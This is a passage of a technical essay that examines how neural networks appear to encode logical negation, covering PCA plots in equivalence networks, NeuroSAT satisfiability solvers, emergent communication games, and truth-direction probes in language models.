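We can see this in a simplified model where a polynomial's vector lists its coefficients for a, b and c. The vector for a is (1, 0, 0) and for −a is (−1, 0, 0), while b is (0, 1, 0) and −b is (0, −1, 0). The negation offsets are (−2, 0, 0) for a and (0, −2, 0) for b, which are perpendicular. The line joining each expression to its negation passes through the centre, but neither line's direction separates plain expressions from negated ones in general. For example, a − b and b − a are negatives of each other, and either could count as the negated one.

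The model also explains why c appears on a diagonal. Three variables need three independent directions, and a flat plot has only two, so the direction for c has to overlap with the others. If c lies on the diagonal between a and b, a + b does too, so c and a + b are hard to tell apart in the plot even if they are far apart in the full space.

Negation cannot be an exact point reflection about the origin for the whole polynomial dataset, because the dataset contains expressions such as a − a, which equal zero. Zero would have to lie at the origin, but the network's vectors all have length 1. The network could instead reverse most coordinates and keep at least one fixed, which might look exactly like a point reflection in a two-dimensional plot.

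### What truth tables alone would produce

The labels for the Boolean panel appear in the slides for the conference talk, where Allamanis and colleagues show 13 formulas without negation and their 13 negations. The plain formulas are:

- a, b and c;
- a ∧ b, a ∧ c and b ∧ c;
- a ∨ b, a ∨ c and b ∨ c;
- a ∧ (b ∨ c), a ∨ (b ∧ c), a ∧ (b ∧ c) and a ∨ (b ∨ c).

None of these formulas contains ¬, so each is true when all the variables are true and false when they are all false. Their negations have the opposite truth values. A network could therefore separate the black points from the red ones just by representing whether a formula is true when a, b and c are all true.

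To see how this selection of formulas would look if a network encoded only truth tables, we can represent each formula as a vector with eight entries, one for each combination of values of the three variables. An entry is +1 where the formula is true and −1 where it is false. Negation flips the sign of every entry, so each formula lies exactly opposite its negation. Every vector has length √8, so dividing by √8 puts them all on the unit sphere, where a neural equivalence network could in principle place them too.

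In a PCA of the 26 vectors, PC1 accounts for 35% of the variance and separates all the plain formulas from all the negated ones. PC2 accounts for another 28% and runs from a ∧ (b ∧ c), which is true in one case, to a ∨ (b ∨ c), which is true in seven.

But this PC1 is not a general negation axis. The formula a ⊕ b is false both when all the variables are true and when they are all false. If we add a ⊕ b and its negation to the plot without recalculating the components, both fall at exactly 0 on PC1, even though their full vectors are opposite.

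So the separation in the Boolean panel could arise because the network encodes truth tables faithfully and the chosen formulas contain no negation. Learning this encoding would be impressive, and it would be consistent with the meaning of negation, but it would not mean that the network has a separate feature for "negated".

*Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae* (2023) uses truth values of this kind explicitly. It compares formulas by their values, +1 or −1, on randomly sampled combinations, then uses PCA to study how many dimensions the embedding needs. Negating a formula reverses all its values, so the opposition between a formula and its negation comes from the ±1 coding.

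### Why a constant step does not fit

As noted for translations, adding a fixed vector d to a vector x of length 1 gives another vector of length 1 only if x·d = −|d|²/2. The vector of the negation, y = x + d, fails this condition, because

y·d = x·d + |d|² = +|d|²/2.

But y must also have a negation, since ¬a is also a formula. The step d could work for at most half of the formulas, and the other half would need −d, so the two steps together make a reflection.

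The network could instead add d and then rescale the result to unit length. Suppose a is at (1, 0) and d is (0, 1). Then ¬a is at (0.71, 0.71) and ¬¬a is at (0.38, 0.92), which is even further from a. Each further negation turns the vector further towards d, and training penalises this because ¬¬a and a belong to the same class.

Reversing a vector has neither problem, because −x has the same length as x and reversing it again gives x. The ¬ block can reverse a vector exactly if the matrix on its linear path is −I and the matrix that multiplies the nonlinear part is zero.

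Rescaling and training on equivalence had nearly ruled out a shared translation in advance, so its absence from the figure is weak evidence about how networks represent negation. The figure is more useful because it suggests that the network reverses many directions at once, although reversing just one would have met the same requirements.

### What the paper leaves unmeasured

The paper and its supplement do not give the explained variance for either panel. By comparison, *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) plots the number embeddings of networks trained to sort, add and multiply, and states that its three components capture about 75% of the variance.

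Allamanis and colleagues do not say how they chose the expressions or which dataset they used to train the networks in the figure. The polynomial panel is also ambiguous because −a can be written in many ways in the data, and the paper does not specify which one they used. They do not show the same plot for other training runs, so it is unclear whether the arrangement is typical.

The evidence for opposition is visual, and two points can lie on opposite sides of a two-dimensional plot but have similar values in most of the other 62 dimensions. A simple measure of opposition would be the average cosine similarity between each expression and its negation, which is −1 for exactly opposite vectors and usually close to 0 for unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions.

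Allamanis and colleagues did not report an intervention either, though one would be easy with this network. A researcher could replace the vector of a with its opposite, pass it through the ∧ block with the vector of b, and check whether the result lands near the vector of ¬a ∧ b. The team published its data and code, so others could run these tests.

### When the architecture guarantees the opposition

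Later plots show similar patterns in other systems. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) finds a roughly symmetric arrangement of variables and their negations in a network that solves logic problems, and *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) finds the symbols for plus and minus at opposite ends of a principal axis. We need to check whether a network's design guarantees such a pattern before we treat it as learned.

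*Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) describes a network where it does. The network guides a program that searches for mathematical proofs. It represents a set of logical clauses as a graph, with nodes for the clauses, the terms and statements inside them, and the symbols. Some symbols are predicates, which stand for properties or relations, such as "is even".

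The choice between a predicate and its negation is often arbitrary. For whole numbers, a mathematician could define "odd" and write "not odd" for "even", or do the reverse. Olšák and colleagues wanted this choice to make no difference to the proof search, so they designed the network such that if the vector of a predicate P is s, the vector of ¬P is −s. They achieve this as follows:

- Every predicate starts at the zero vector, which is its own opposite.
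- Each link between a predicate and a statement carries a sign, +1 or −1, that records whether the statement negates the predicate. The network multiplies messages to the predicate by this sign.
- The network combines the messages using their average and the sum of their maximum and minimum. For messages 3 and −1, this sum is 2, and for −3 and 1 it is −2. The maximum alone would give 3 and 1, which are not opposite.
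- The predicate's update uses the function tanh, which is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Olšák and colleagues prove the symmetry one layer at a time. Suppose ¬P replaces P throughout the clauses, and that after some layer this has reversed P's vector and left every other vector unchanged. In the next layer, all the messages to P change sign, so its new vector does too. The messages from P to the statements contain the product of its vector and the link's sign, which stays the same because both factors have changed sign. The starting vectors also have this symmetry, so it holds at every layer.

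The proof does not depend on the values of the matrices, so the opposition exists even before training. In a plot of the vectors of P and ¬P from the two versions of the problem, the points would lie exactly opposite each other about the origin, and the plot would give no evidence of what the network had learned. The guarantee covers only predicates. Replacing P with ¬P throughout leaves the vectors of clauses and statements unchanged, and the network does not force a statement and its negation to have opposite vectors.

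The neural equivalence network could have a weaker symmetry of this kind, depending on its nonlinear function, which appears only as σ in the published formula. If σ is odd, changing the sign of all the inputs to any block changes the sign of its output. This matches the mathematics for sums and differences, since (−a) + (−b) = −(a + b), so if two polynomials lie opposite their negatives, their sum can too.

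An odd block creates a conflict for ∧. If ¬a and ¬b lie opposite a and b, the block puts ¬a ∧ ¬b opposite a ∧ b. Exact opposition would also put ¬(a ∧ b) there, even though the two formulas differ when exactly one of a and b is true. Multiplication has a similar problem, since (−a)·(−b) equals ab but an odd block would place it opposite ab. So if σ is odd, Boolean formulas and polynomials with products cannot all lie exactly opposite their negations, while the architecture favours exact opposition for sums and differences. These constraints disappear if σ is not odd.

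## Mirror images in a communication game and a satisfiability solver

Two other studies, both of networks far smaller than current systems, have plots much like that of Allamanis and colleagues, with negations opposite their originals. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) studies a pair of networks that play a communication game. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduces NeuroSAT, a network that looks for solutions to logic problems. In both cases researchers also checked the plots against the networks' behaviour, and the results support different conclusions about what the opposition means.

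### How a message gets its meaning

In the game, a speaker and a listener both see a scene of 1 to 20 objects with attributes such as colour and shape, but only the speaker sees which objects are the targets. The speaker sends a message, which the listener must use to pick out the targets. FitzGerald and colleagues had earlier collected 4,170 human-written descriptions, each with a matching logical formula, for 273 rounds of this game.

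Andreas and Klein used neural networks for both players. The speaker network takes the scene and the targets and outputs a message of 64 numbers. For each object in the scene, the listener network takes the message and that object's features and outputs yes or no. They trained the two networks on randomly generated scenes, without any human language, until the listener was almost always right.

There is no dictionary for such messages, so Andreas and Klein defined a message's meaning by the listener's decisions. They kept the message fixed, ran the listener on other scenes from the dataset, and recorded which objects it accepted in a table, which they treated as the message's meaning. They needed other scenes because, if the only red objects in the original scene are also its only triangles, a message meaning "red" and one meaning "triangle" produce the same answers there. They also made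 a table for each human description by evaluating its formula in the same scenes. A message and a description count as equivalent if their tables are identical.

By this measure, the networks' messages often resembled human descriptions. When the speaker network and a person described the same targets in the same scene, the two tables agreed on 92% of objects, 63% of whole scenes and 35% of full tables. Andreas and Klein compared these results with a "literal" theory, in which the listener accepts only objects that exactly match one of the original targets. That theory predicted 74% of objects, 27% of scenes and 5% of tables.

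### Fitting a matrix for "not"

To study negation, Andreas and Klein looked for pairs of messages, f and f′, where f has the same table as some formula e and f′ has the same table as ¬e. For example, the listener might accept exactly the red objects when given f and exactly the non-red objects when given f′. The networks never saw the formulas; Andreas and Klein used them only to check that f′ means the negation of f.

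They then assumed that a single matrix N takes every message f to its negation f′, and estimated N by least squares, minimising the sum of ‖Nf − f′‖², the squared distance between the predicted and actual negation, over the training pairs. A good fit to these pairs would prove little, because N has 64 × 64 = 4,096 adjustable entries. If there were 64 or fewer pairs with linearly independent f, some N would fit them perfectly even if the f′ were random.

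They therefore tested N on new messages. For each test message f with a known meaning e, they gave the listener Nf in place of a real message and compared the listener's decisions with those that ¬e requires.

| Theory of how the listener responds to Nf | Objects | Scenes | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical negation | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| Literal | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |

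Matrices fitted in a similar way for "or" and "and" did less well. For "or", they agreed with logic on 92% of objects and 19% of full tables, and for "and", on 90% of objects and 37% of full tables.

Andreas and Klein also plotted the messages on their principal components. The predicted negations Nf lie close to real messages with the negated meaning, and they describe negation as roughly "mirroring across a central point", which is a point reflection.

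### What the listener adds to the plot

The listener uses all 64 numbers of a message, so its decisions can reveal errors in Nf that a two-dimensional plot hides. In this game, "not e" means accepting exactly the objects that e excludes, so the listener's decisions, unlike the plot, can also distinguish negation from some other property that happens to reverse with it.

Running Nf through the listener is also an intervention, because Andreas and Klein changed the message, and the listener's decisions changed largely as predicted. This is evidence that the rule works on new messages, that it carries the meaning of negation, and that the listener's output depends on it. But the speaker computes the message for "not red" directly from a scene and its targets, as it does any other message, and nothing indicates that it applies N along the way.

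The 45% is harder to interpret because a table counts as correct only if every decision in every scene is correct, and the paper does not say how many scenes the tables contain. If errors were independent, a listener that was right about 97% of objects would get all of a seven-object scene right 81% of the time, and all of four such scenes right 43% of the time. If the tables contain many more than four scenes, the errors must be concentrated in certain messages, so that N works perfectly for some meanings and poorly for others. The paper does not break the errors down by meaning.

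Andreas and Klein tested only messages whose tables matched a known formula, so uncertainty about the original messages cannot explain the errors. The errors may have occurred because the relation between messages and their negations is not linear, or because there were too few pairs to estimate N well. The result may not hold for the messages they left out.

The scores also do not establish what kind of rule negation is. The literal and random theories are alternative predictions of the listener's decisions rather than other ways of transforming the message. Andreas and Klein do not describe N itself or report how well the listener would have done with −f, or with f plus a constant offset. If negation were an exact point reflection, N would have to be −I, because a matrix always maps the origin to itself.

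A simplified listener shows why opposite messages might work. Suppose it represents each object by a vector g and accepts the object if the dot product f·g with the message f is positive. Replacing f with −f reverses the sign of every dot product, so the listener accepts exactly the objects it previously rejected. The real listener is more complicated, so −f need not have this effect.

Andreas and Klein never applied N twice. They could have given N²f to the listener and checked whether its decisions matched e again. The decisions would match if N took f exactly to f′ and f′ exactly to f, but N is only approximate, and applying it twice could compound its errors. In their conclusion, they call the repeated application of such transformations a major open question.

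### Later communication games

Later work moved to messages made of discrete symbols. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) builds on games that Steinert-Threlkeld proposed in 2016, in which the speaker has fewer symbols than there are situations to describe. The designers reserve one symbol for negation, and both players treat it as the negation mark from the start. Players who do not use it can succeed at most half the time. This setup tests whether players learn to use the mark, not whether negation emerges as a regular transformation of messages.

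Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, trained a "teacher" network to describe concepts such as "blue or rectangle" to a "student" network, using up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 14. Some concepts had negated parts. They then trained separate models to build the message for a combined concept from the messages for its parts, and tested these models on unseen combinations. Like Andreas and Klein, they judged the constructed messages by the receiving network's behaviour. In the version of the game where teacher and student see different pictures, the student was 70% accurate with constructed messages and 84% accurate with the teacher's own, compared with 50% by chance.

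These scores cover "and" and "or" together and do not isolate negation. Mu and Goodman describe the learned operations as "not particularly interpretable", and they leave more deeply nested concepts to future work. Like the simplified listener above, their student scores each picture by the dot product of the encoded message and the picture's vector, so reversing the encoded message would reverse all of its decisions regardless of what it had learned.

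### A network that searches for solutions

In a satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether a formula's variables can be assigned true or false so that the formula is true. An assignment that does this is called a satisfying assignment. The formula is usually a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) has two clauses and four literals, and it is true when exactly one of x and y is true.

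NeuroSAT gives every literal and every clause a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same vector, and all clauses start with another. The network then repeats two steps:

- Each clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its vector.
- Each literal adds up messages from the clauses that contain it, and updates its vector using this sum and the current vector of its own negation.

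In the second step, an operation called Flip swaps the vectors of x and ¬x. Sending information along the links of a graph in this way is called message passing. After 26 rounds of message passing in training, a small network converts each literal's vector into a number, called its vote. NeuroSAT uses the average vote to classify the formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT only on whether each problem was satisfiable, with no satisfying assignments in the training data. They generated the problems in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differ only in whether one literal in one clause is negated, so crude statistics such as the number of clauses could not distinguish them. The test problems had 40 variables and almost 200 clauses on average, and NeuroSAT classified 85% of them correctly. The authors say that it is far less reliable than conventional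 solvers.

### The late split into two clusters

To find out what NeuroSAT was computing, Selsam and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the literals' vectors at every second round from 12 to 26. They coloured each literal by whether it is true or false in the satisfying assignment that the network eventually finds. The colours are mixed until the end of the run, when they separate into two clusters. The votes change at the same time, from weakly favouring "unsatisfiable" to strongly favouring "satisfiable".

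This arrangement could be checked by extracting an assignment from the vectors. Selsam and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to find the centres of two clusters, Δ₁ and Δ₂. For each variable x, they compared two options:

‖x − Δ₁‖² + ‖¬x − Δ₂‖² and ‖x − Δ₂‖² + ‖¬x − Δ₁‖²

where x and ¬x stand for the vectors of the two literals. The smaller sum determines which literal goes with which cluster, so the two always get opposite truth values. The clusters have no labels, so the researchers tried both ways of calling one "true" and the other "false", and substituted the resulting assignments into the formula.

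This produced a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable test problems. NeuroSAT classified 73% of them as satisfiable, so the clusters contained a solution nearly as often as the network gave the right answer. An arbitrary split would almost never satisfy so many clauses.

Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, confirmed the pattern in a simplified NeuroSAT with 16 numbers per vector. They removed the votes and classified formulas only by how clearly the literals formed two clusters, which gave the same 85% accuracy. They also found that true literals from different formulas end up in one region of the space and false literals in another, so each cluster has the same meaning across formulas.

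### True and false, or plain and negated?

A reader who sees x and ¬x on opposite sides of a NeuroSAT plot might conclude that one side holds the plain literals and the other the negated ones. In fact, one side holds the literals that are true under the network's current assignment. The formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) has two solutions:

| Solution | Literals on the "true" side | Literals on the "false" side |
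|---|---|---|
| x true, y false | x, ¬y | ¬x, y |
| x false, y true | ¬x, y | x, ¬y |

In both solutions, each side has one plain and one negated literal. If we coloured the points by negation mark, as in the plots of neural equivalence networks, each side would have both colours even though every literal lies opposite its negation.

NeuroSAT processes all literals the same way, and its input specifies only which clauses each literal belongs to and which literals are paired, so nothing in the input identifies which literals carry the negation sign. If we swapped x and ¬x throughout a formula, their vectors would also swap.

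The design does not guarantee that x and ¬x will separate. In the example formula, each of the four literals appears in exactly one clause, with one other literal, and all four start with the same vector. Each round therefore gives them the same new vector, at least in exact arithmetic, so the original NeuroSAT could never choose between the two solutions. x and ¬x can separate only if the formula or the starting vectors are asymmetric in some way.

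Hůla and colleagues introduced the second kind of asymmetry by starting the literals at random vectors. For a large share of satisfiable problems, different starting vectors led to different solutions of the same formula. Two different solutions assign opposite values to at least one variable, so that variable's literals change sides while the formula, including its negation marks, stays the same.

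A network with no separate vectors for negated literals can also produce the two clusters. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) trained networks that have one vector per variable and represent negation only in the links between variables and clauses. When such a network was trained only to classify formulas, clustering its variable vectors recovered satisfying assignments for 52.2% of satisfiable problems, compared with 59.2% for a network with separate vectors for x and ¬x.

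The meaning of the clusters also depends on the training data, so the two clusters do not always mean "true" and "false". Selsam and colleagues trained the NeuroSAT architecture on problems where every unsatisfiable formula contained one of a few small sets of contradictory clauses. On the test set, this network put the literals involved in the contradiction in their own cluster 98% of the time.

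The opposition in the communication game is between a meaning and its negation, while in NeuroSAT it is between the literals that are currently true and those that are currently false. The plots alone could support either interpretation. The evidence that distinguishes them comes from the listener's decisions in the game and, for NeuroSAT, from substituting the assignment into the formula.

### What the two components contain

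In December 2024, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues analysed NeuroSAT's principal components in more detail in *Concept Learning in the Wild*. They ran the network for 500 rounds on formulas with three literals per clause, most of which had 500 to 2,000 variables. They averaged the covariance matrices of the literals' vectors over all rounds and formulas, and computed the principal components from the average. PC1 accounts for about 90% of the variance and PC2 for about 8%.

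A literal and its negation usually have opposite positions on PC1 and similar positions on PC2, so the plot shows them roughly reflected across the PC2 axis rather than through the origin. Shoham and colleagues used the sign of a literal's PC1 coordinate as its truth value, and counted a contradiction whenever a literal and its negation had the same sign. If the signs were random and independent, half of the variables would have contradictions.

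| Type of formula | Contradictions using PC1 | Contradictions using 16 entries of PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, few clauses per variable (0.5 to 1.6) | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Random, many clauses per variable (3.75 to 4.25) | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Built around a known solution | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The rate is highest for formulas with few clauses, where some variables appear only in plain form or only in negated form. The missing literal receives no messages from clauses, so its position means little.

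The signs change as the network runs. After the first round, they match a simple majority vote, in which a variable is true if it appears plain at least as often as negated. The network changes the values of tens of variables per round over about the first 30 rounds, then fewer than two per round on average. When a variable's value changes, its literals cross to the other side of the plot, although their negation marks stay the same.

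Literals tend to lie farther from zero on PC1 when they have more support, meaning the number of clauses in which they are the only true literal. Changing the variable's value would make those clauses false. In formulas with many clauses, 81% of the literals with no support lie within 1.5 of zero, while 92% of those with a support of three lie between 2.6 and 3.2 from zero. The literals that cross sides are the ones near zero, where changing the variable's value would make few clauses false.

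This encoding is weaker when NeuroSAT fails to find a solution. The 92% falls to 76% when the final assignment is close to a solution and to 61% when it is far from one. Shoham and colleagues take this as a sign that support is central to how the network works, although harder formulas could cause both the failure and the weaker encoding.

In another experiment, they took formulas built around a known solution, chose three variables whose values are the same in every solution, and added one clause that contradicts those values. The new clause was one of about 15,000, but the three variables moved to the part of PC1 where support is zero. When they chose variables whose values can vary between solutions, adding such a clause had no visible effect. They judged this by eye from 100 plots.

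Together, the two components indicate how often a variable appears in the formula, plain or negated, though PC2 has no simple meaning by itself. Variables with the same number of appearances lie along the same arch in the plot, and the arches for different numbers are partly separate. In formulas with many clauses, 83% of the variables that appear once are closest to the correct arch, but only 49% of those that appear twice are. The number of appearances is the same for x and ¬x, which fits their similar positions on PC2. So the part of the vector that stays the same appears to describe the variable, and the part that reverses holds its current value.

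### Sparse components and a smaller network

Shoham and colleagues also tested whether they could simplify the components and the network. They first kept only the 16 largest of the 128 entries in each component and set the others to zero. The contradiction rates barely changed (see the table), but the assignment after the first round, which had been identical to the majority vote with the full component, now differed from it on 14% to 20% of variables. The network still ran with all 128 numbers, so this test simplifies only how a researcher reads the vectors and does not establish that the network could do without the other 112.

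They then built a network with 91% fewer parameters than NeuroSAT. It could not learn from the single bit of supervision used to train NeuroSAT, so they compressed both networks' vectors from 128 numbers to 64 and trained the smaller network to match NeuroSAT's compressed vectors. They would have preferred to match only the leading principal components, but PCA did not fit their training method. The smaller network's success therefore does not show what PC1 and PC2 contribute on their own.

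The paper's main text describes the smaller network's accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's, but the appendix shows lower accuracy for the smaller network on random formulas with many clauses. At 4.0 clauses per variable, NeuroSAT found a solution for 67% of formulas and the smaller network for 45%. At 4.25, the figures were 43% and 16%. The two networks did about equally well on formulas built around a known solution.

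The smaller network's plots also show x and ¬x on opposite sides, but this is weaker evidence than the same pattern in NeuroSAT. NeuroSAT receives the negation's vector separately, while the smaller network receives the difference between a literal's vector and its negation's vector. This difference is x − ¬x for one literal and ¬x − x for the other, so part of the two literals' input is exactly opposite by design.

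### Later solvers

NeuroSAT remains in use as a point of comparison, for instance in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026). Some newer networks represent the relation between x and ¬x explicitly. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs*, give each variable a shared part s and a sign-changing part r, and set

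vector of x = s + r

vector of ¬x = s − r.

Any two vectors can be written this way, so the form does not restrict where they lie, but it lets the network use the two parts for different purposes. The task is to predict which variables are involved in a contradiction. The answer does not depend on which literal carries the negation mark, so Sun and colleagues base the prediction only on s. They also train the network to give consistent predictions when every literal in the formula changes sign.

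The starting vectors differ from NeuroSAT's. In one of the two options that Sun and colleagues describe, all variables start with identical vectors, and therefore with the same s and r. Every plain literal then starts at s + r and every negated one at s − r. Unless r is zero, a plot would separate the literals by negation mark even before the first round of message passing, when the network has not processed any clauses.

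## The word "not", polarity and truth in language models

Negating a sentence changes several things at once. "Paris is not in France" adds the word "not" to "Paris is in France", denies something instead of asserting it, and is false instead of true. If a language model's vectors for such sentences separate along some axis, that axis could represent the word "not", the statement's polarity (asserting or denying), or the way its truth combines with its polarity, and any of these can look like negation in a plot.

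### One fact in four versions

Writing one fact in four versions helps separate these readings. Let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones.

| Version | Polarity p | Truth τ | Product τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
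| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An axis that follows p puts the two affirmative sentences on one side and the two negated ones on the other. It may track polarity or merely the word "not", and we can't tell which from these four sentences, because "not" occurs in exactly the negated ones. Distinguishing the two requires sentences whose polarity doesn't match the presence of "not". "It is false that Paris is in France" denies something without using "not", while "Paris is not only in France but is its capital" contains "not" but affirms that Paris is in France.

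The product τp is +1 for the two sentences that mention France and −1 for the two that mention Australia, so it shows whether the city and country match, regardless of "not". Along an axis that follows τp, true statements lie above false ones if they are affirmative and below them if they are negated. The axis does not separate negated from affirmative statements, since each group has one sentence at +1 and one at −1, although the reversal makes it look related to negation.

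The vectors of the four sentences can be broken down in the same way:

x = m + p·n + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here m is the average of the four vectors, n is the effect of polarity (or of the word), t_G is the effect of truth, and t_P is the effect of the product. The names t_G and t_P come from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), where they stand for the general and the polarity-sensitive truth directions. Any four vectors fit this formula exactly because it has four adjustable vectors, so for a single fact it only rewrites the original four in another form. The substantive claim is that n, t_G and t_P are nearly the same for other facts.

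Suppose they do, and suppose the three vectors are perpendicular, with lengths of 3 for n, 1.5 for t_P and 1 for t_G. The variances along them are then 9, 2.25 and 1. If we ignore differences between facts, PC1 separates sentences with and without "not", PC2 separates matching from mismatched countries, and the two together account for 92% of the variance. A plot of PC1 and PC2 therefore doesn't show truth, even though true and false statements separate perfectly along t_G.

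### Classifiers that failed on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's internal vectors, and these classifiers were highly accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recall noticing that the statements contained no negations. When they added negated statements, the classifiers did not generalise to them, even after training on other negated sentences.

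In those experiments, which used the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, classifiers trained on other topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of a set of scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions of such facts, depending on the layer. Adding negated statements about companies and the affirmative scientific facts to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned another property that correlates with truth in the training data.

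The score below 50% suggests that the classifiers partly followed τp, since a classifier that could not tell true negated statements from false ones would get about half of them right. In affirmative statements p is always +1, so τ and τp are identical, and training only on affirmative statements cannot teach a classifier to follow one rather than the other.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plotted the principal components of affirmative and negated statements. According to Bürger and colleagues' summary of the results, a linear classifier trained on both kinds of statement about one topic also worked on other topics, but one trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. The results did not establish whether the models had a single direction for truth or separate directions for different types of statement.

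### Why Burns and colleagues removed the answer word

The problem of a word's signal masking the signal for truth had already come up in work without truth labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used contrast pairs, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". Only one answer in each pair is correct, and the method has no label showing which.

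Let w be the effect of ending in "Yes" as opposed to "No", let t be the effect of being correct, and let s be +1 if "Yes" is the correct answer and −1 if "No" is. In a simple additive model, the difference between the two halves of a pair is

x_yes − x_no = 2w + 2s·t.

The first term is the same for every pair. If "Yes" is correct half the time, multiplying each difference by its own transpose and averaging the results gives 4(wwᵀ + ttᵀ), because the cross terms cancel. When w and t are perpendicular, the leading direction is that of the longer vector. This is likely to be w, since the answer word is the model's most recent input and differs between the two members of every pair.

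Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. This removes w and leaves differences of 2s·t, whose leading principal component is t. PCA on the differences would remove their average anyway when it centres the data. But they also trained a probe on the pairs, and the probe does no centring. They trained it to give the two halves probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 50%, which it could do without the subtraction just by detecting the answer word.

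Subtracting averages does not always remove the effect of "not". Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and their probes still learned to detect which statement contained the negation. The subtraction removes only the word's average effect, and that effect may vary between statements.

### Two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They collected affirmative statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated each by inserting "not". This gave twelve datasets, each with one topic and one polarity. For every statement they took the vector at the final token in layer 12, where true and false statements separated most clearly. They then modelled the vector of a statement in dataset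 i as

μ_i + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ_i is the average vector of the dataset, and fitted t_G and t_P by least squares.

This formula has no p·n term. Affirmative and negated statements about cities have separate averages. Whatever "not" adds to all the negated ones becomes part of their average, so this effect is in neither t_G nor t_P, however large it is.

They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every true statement lies below every false one. t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P scored close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from the product τp.

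The model explains why the earlier classifiers failed. For affirmative statements p is 1, so truth appears along t_A = t_G + t_P. For negated statements p is −1, and truth appears along t_N = t_G − t_P. Suppose a classifier learns t_A from affirmative statements and then receives a negated one. Apart from the dataset's average, the statement's dot product with t_A is

τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

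This holds whatever the angle between t_G and t_P. If t_G is longer, the classifier's direction also works for negated statements. If t_P is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones, and if the two are equally long, it does not separate them. A trained classifier may not learn exactly t_A, because it also takes into account how the vectors scatter around their averages, so the formula gives only the tendency. In the plots of Bürger and colleagues, true and false negated statements overlap heavily along t_A, which suggests that t_G and t_P had similar lengths in layer 12.

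True and false comparisons of numbers, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model does not class every statement as affirmative or negated. It is also possible that t_P represents whether two things belong together, as Paris and France do, and that this distinction may not apply to fifty-one and sixty-seven.

True and false statements separate along t_G, but the best cut-off differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements, so Bürger and colleagues needed a third direction to detect false statements. They trained a classifier to find a polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative statements, and judged each statement's truth from its positions along this direction and t_G. This method classified 94% of statements on new topics correctly. The polarity direction corresponds to n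 in the four-version formula, not to t_P, despite the similar names. It could be a direction for the word "not", since the English negated statements they trained it on all contain a negation of that kind. The method's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points on German translations, where the negating word is usually "nicht", but this is weak evidence against a link to the English word because the method relies mostly on t_G.

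Bürger and colleagues study what can be read from the vectors. They leave for future work the step of changing vectors along these directions and observing the output, which other researchers have done with a "not" direction in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What inserting "not" does to a vector

Taken together, n, t_G and t_P imply a specific geometric form for negation. Inserting "not" into an affirmative statement changes p from +1 to −1 and also reverses τ. The product τp stays the same, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both name the right country. The negation offset is therefore

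−2n − 2τ·t_G

where τ is the truth value before the insertion. Negation is a translation along n and a reflection along t_G, and it does nothing along t_P, although t_P is the direction with "polarity" in its name.

If half of the statements are true, the second term cancels in the average negation offset, leaving −2n. Averaging therefore keeps the effect of the word or of polarity but removes the effect on truth. The individual offsets still show that effect, since "Paris is in France" moves by −2n − 2t_G and "Paris is in Australia" by −2n + 2t_G. But if n is much longer than t_G, the two lines look almost parallel in a plot, and negation looks like a plain translation.

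Adding −2n to the vector of "Paris is in France" would change its polarity along n to p = −1 but leave its truth value along t_G at τ = +1. The product pτ would then be −1, while the value along t_P would still be +1. None of the four versions has this combination of values, so adding even a very regular average offset to a sentence's vector need not produce the vector of its negation. The design also contains no double negations, so it cannot show whether a second "not" would undo the step along n.

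### The components of truth-related variance

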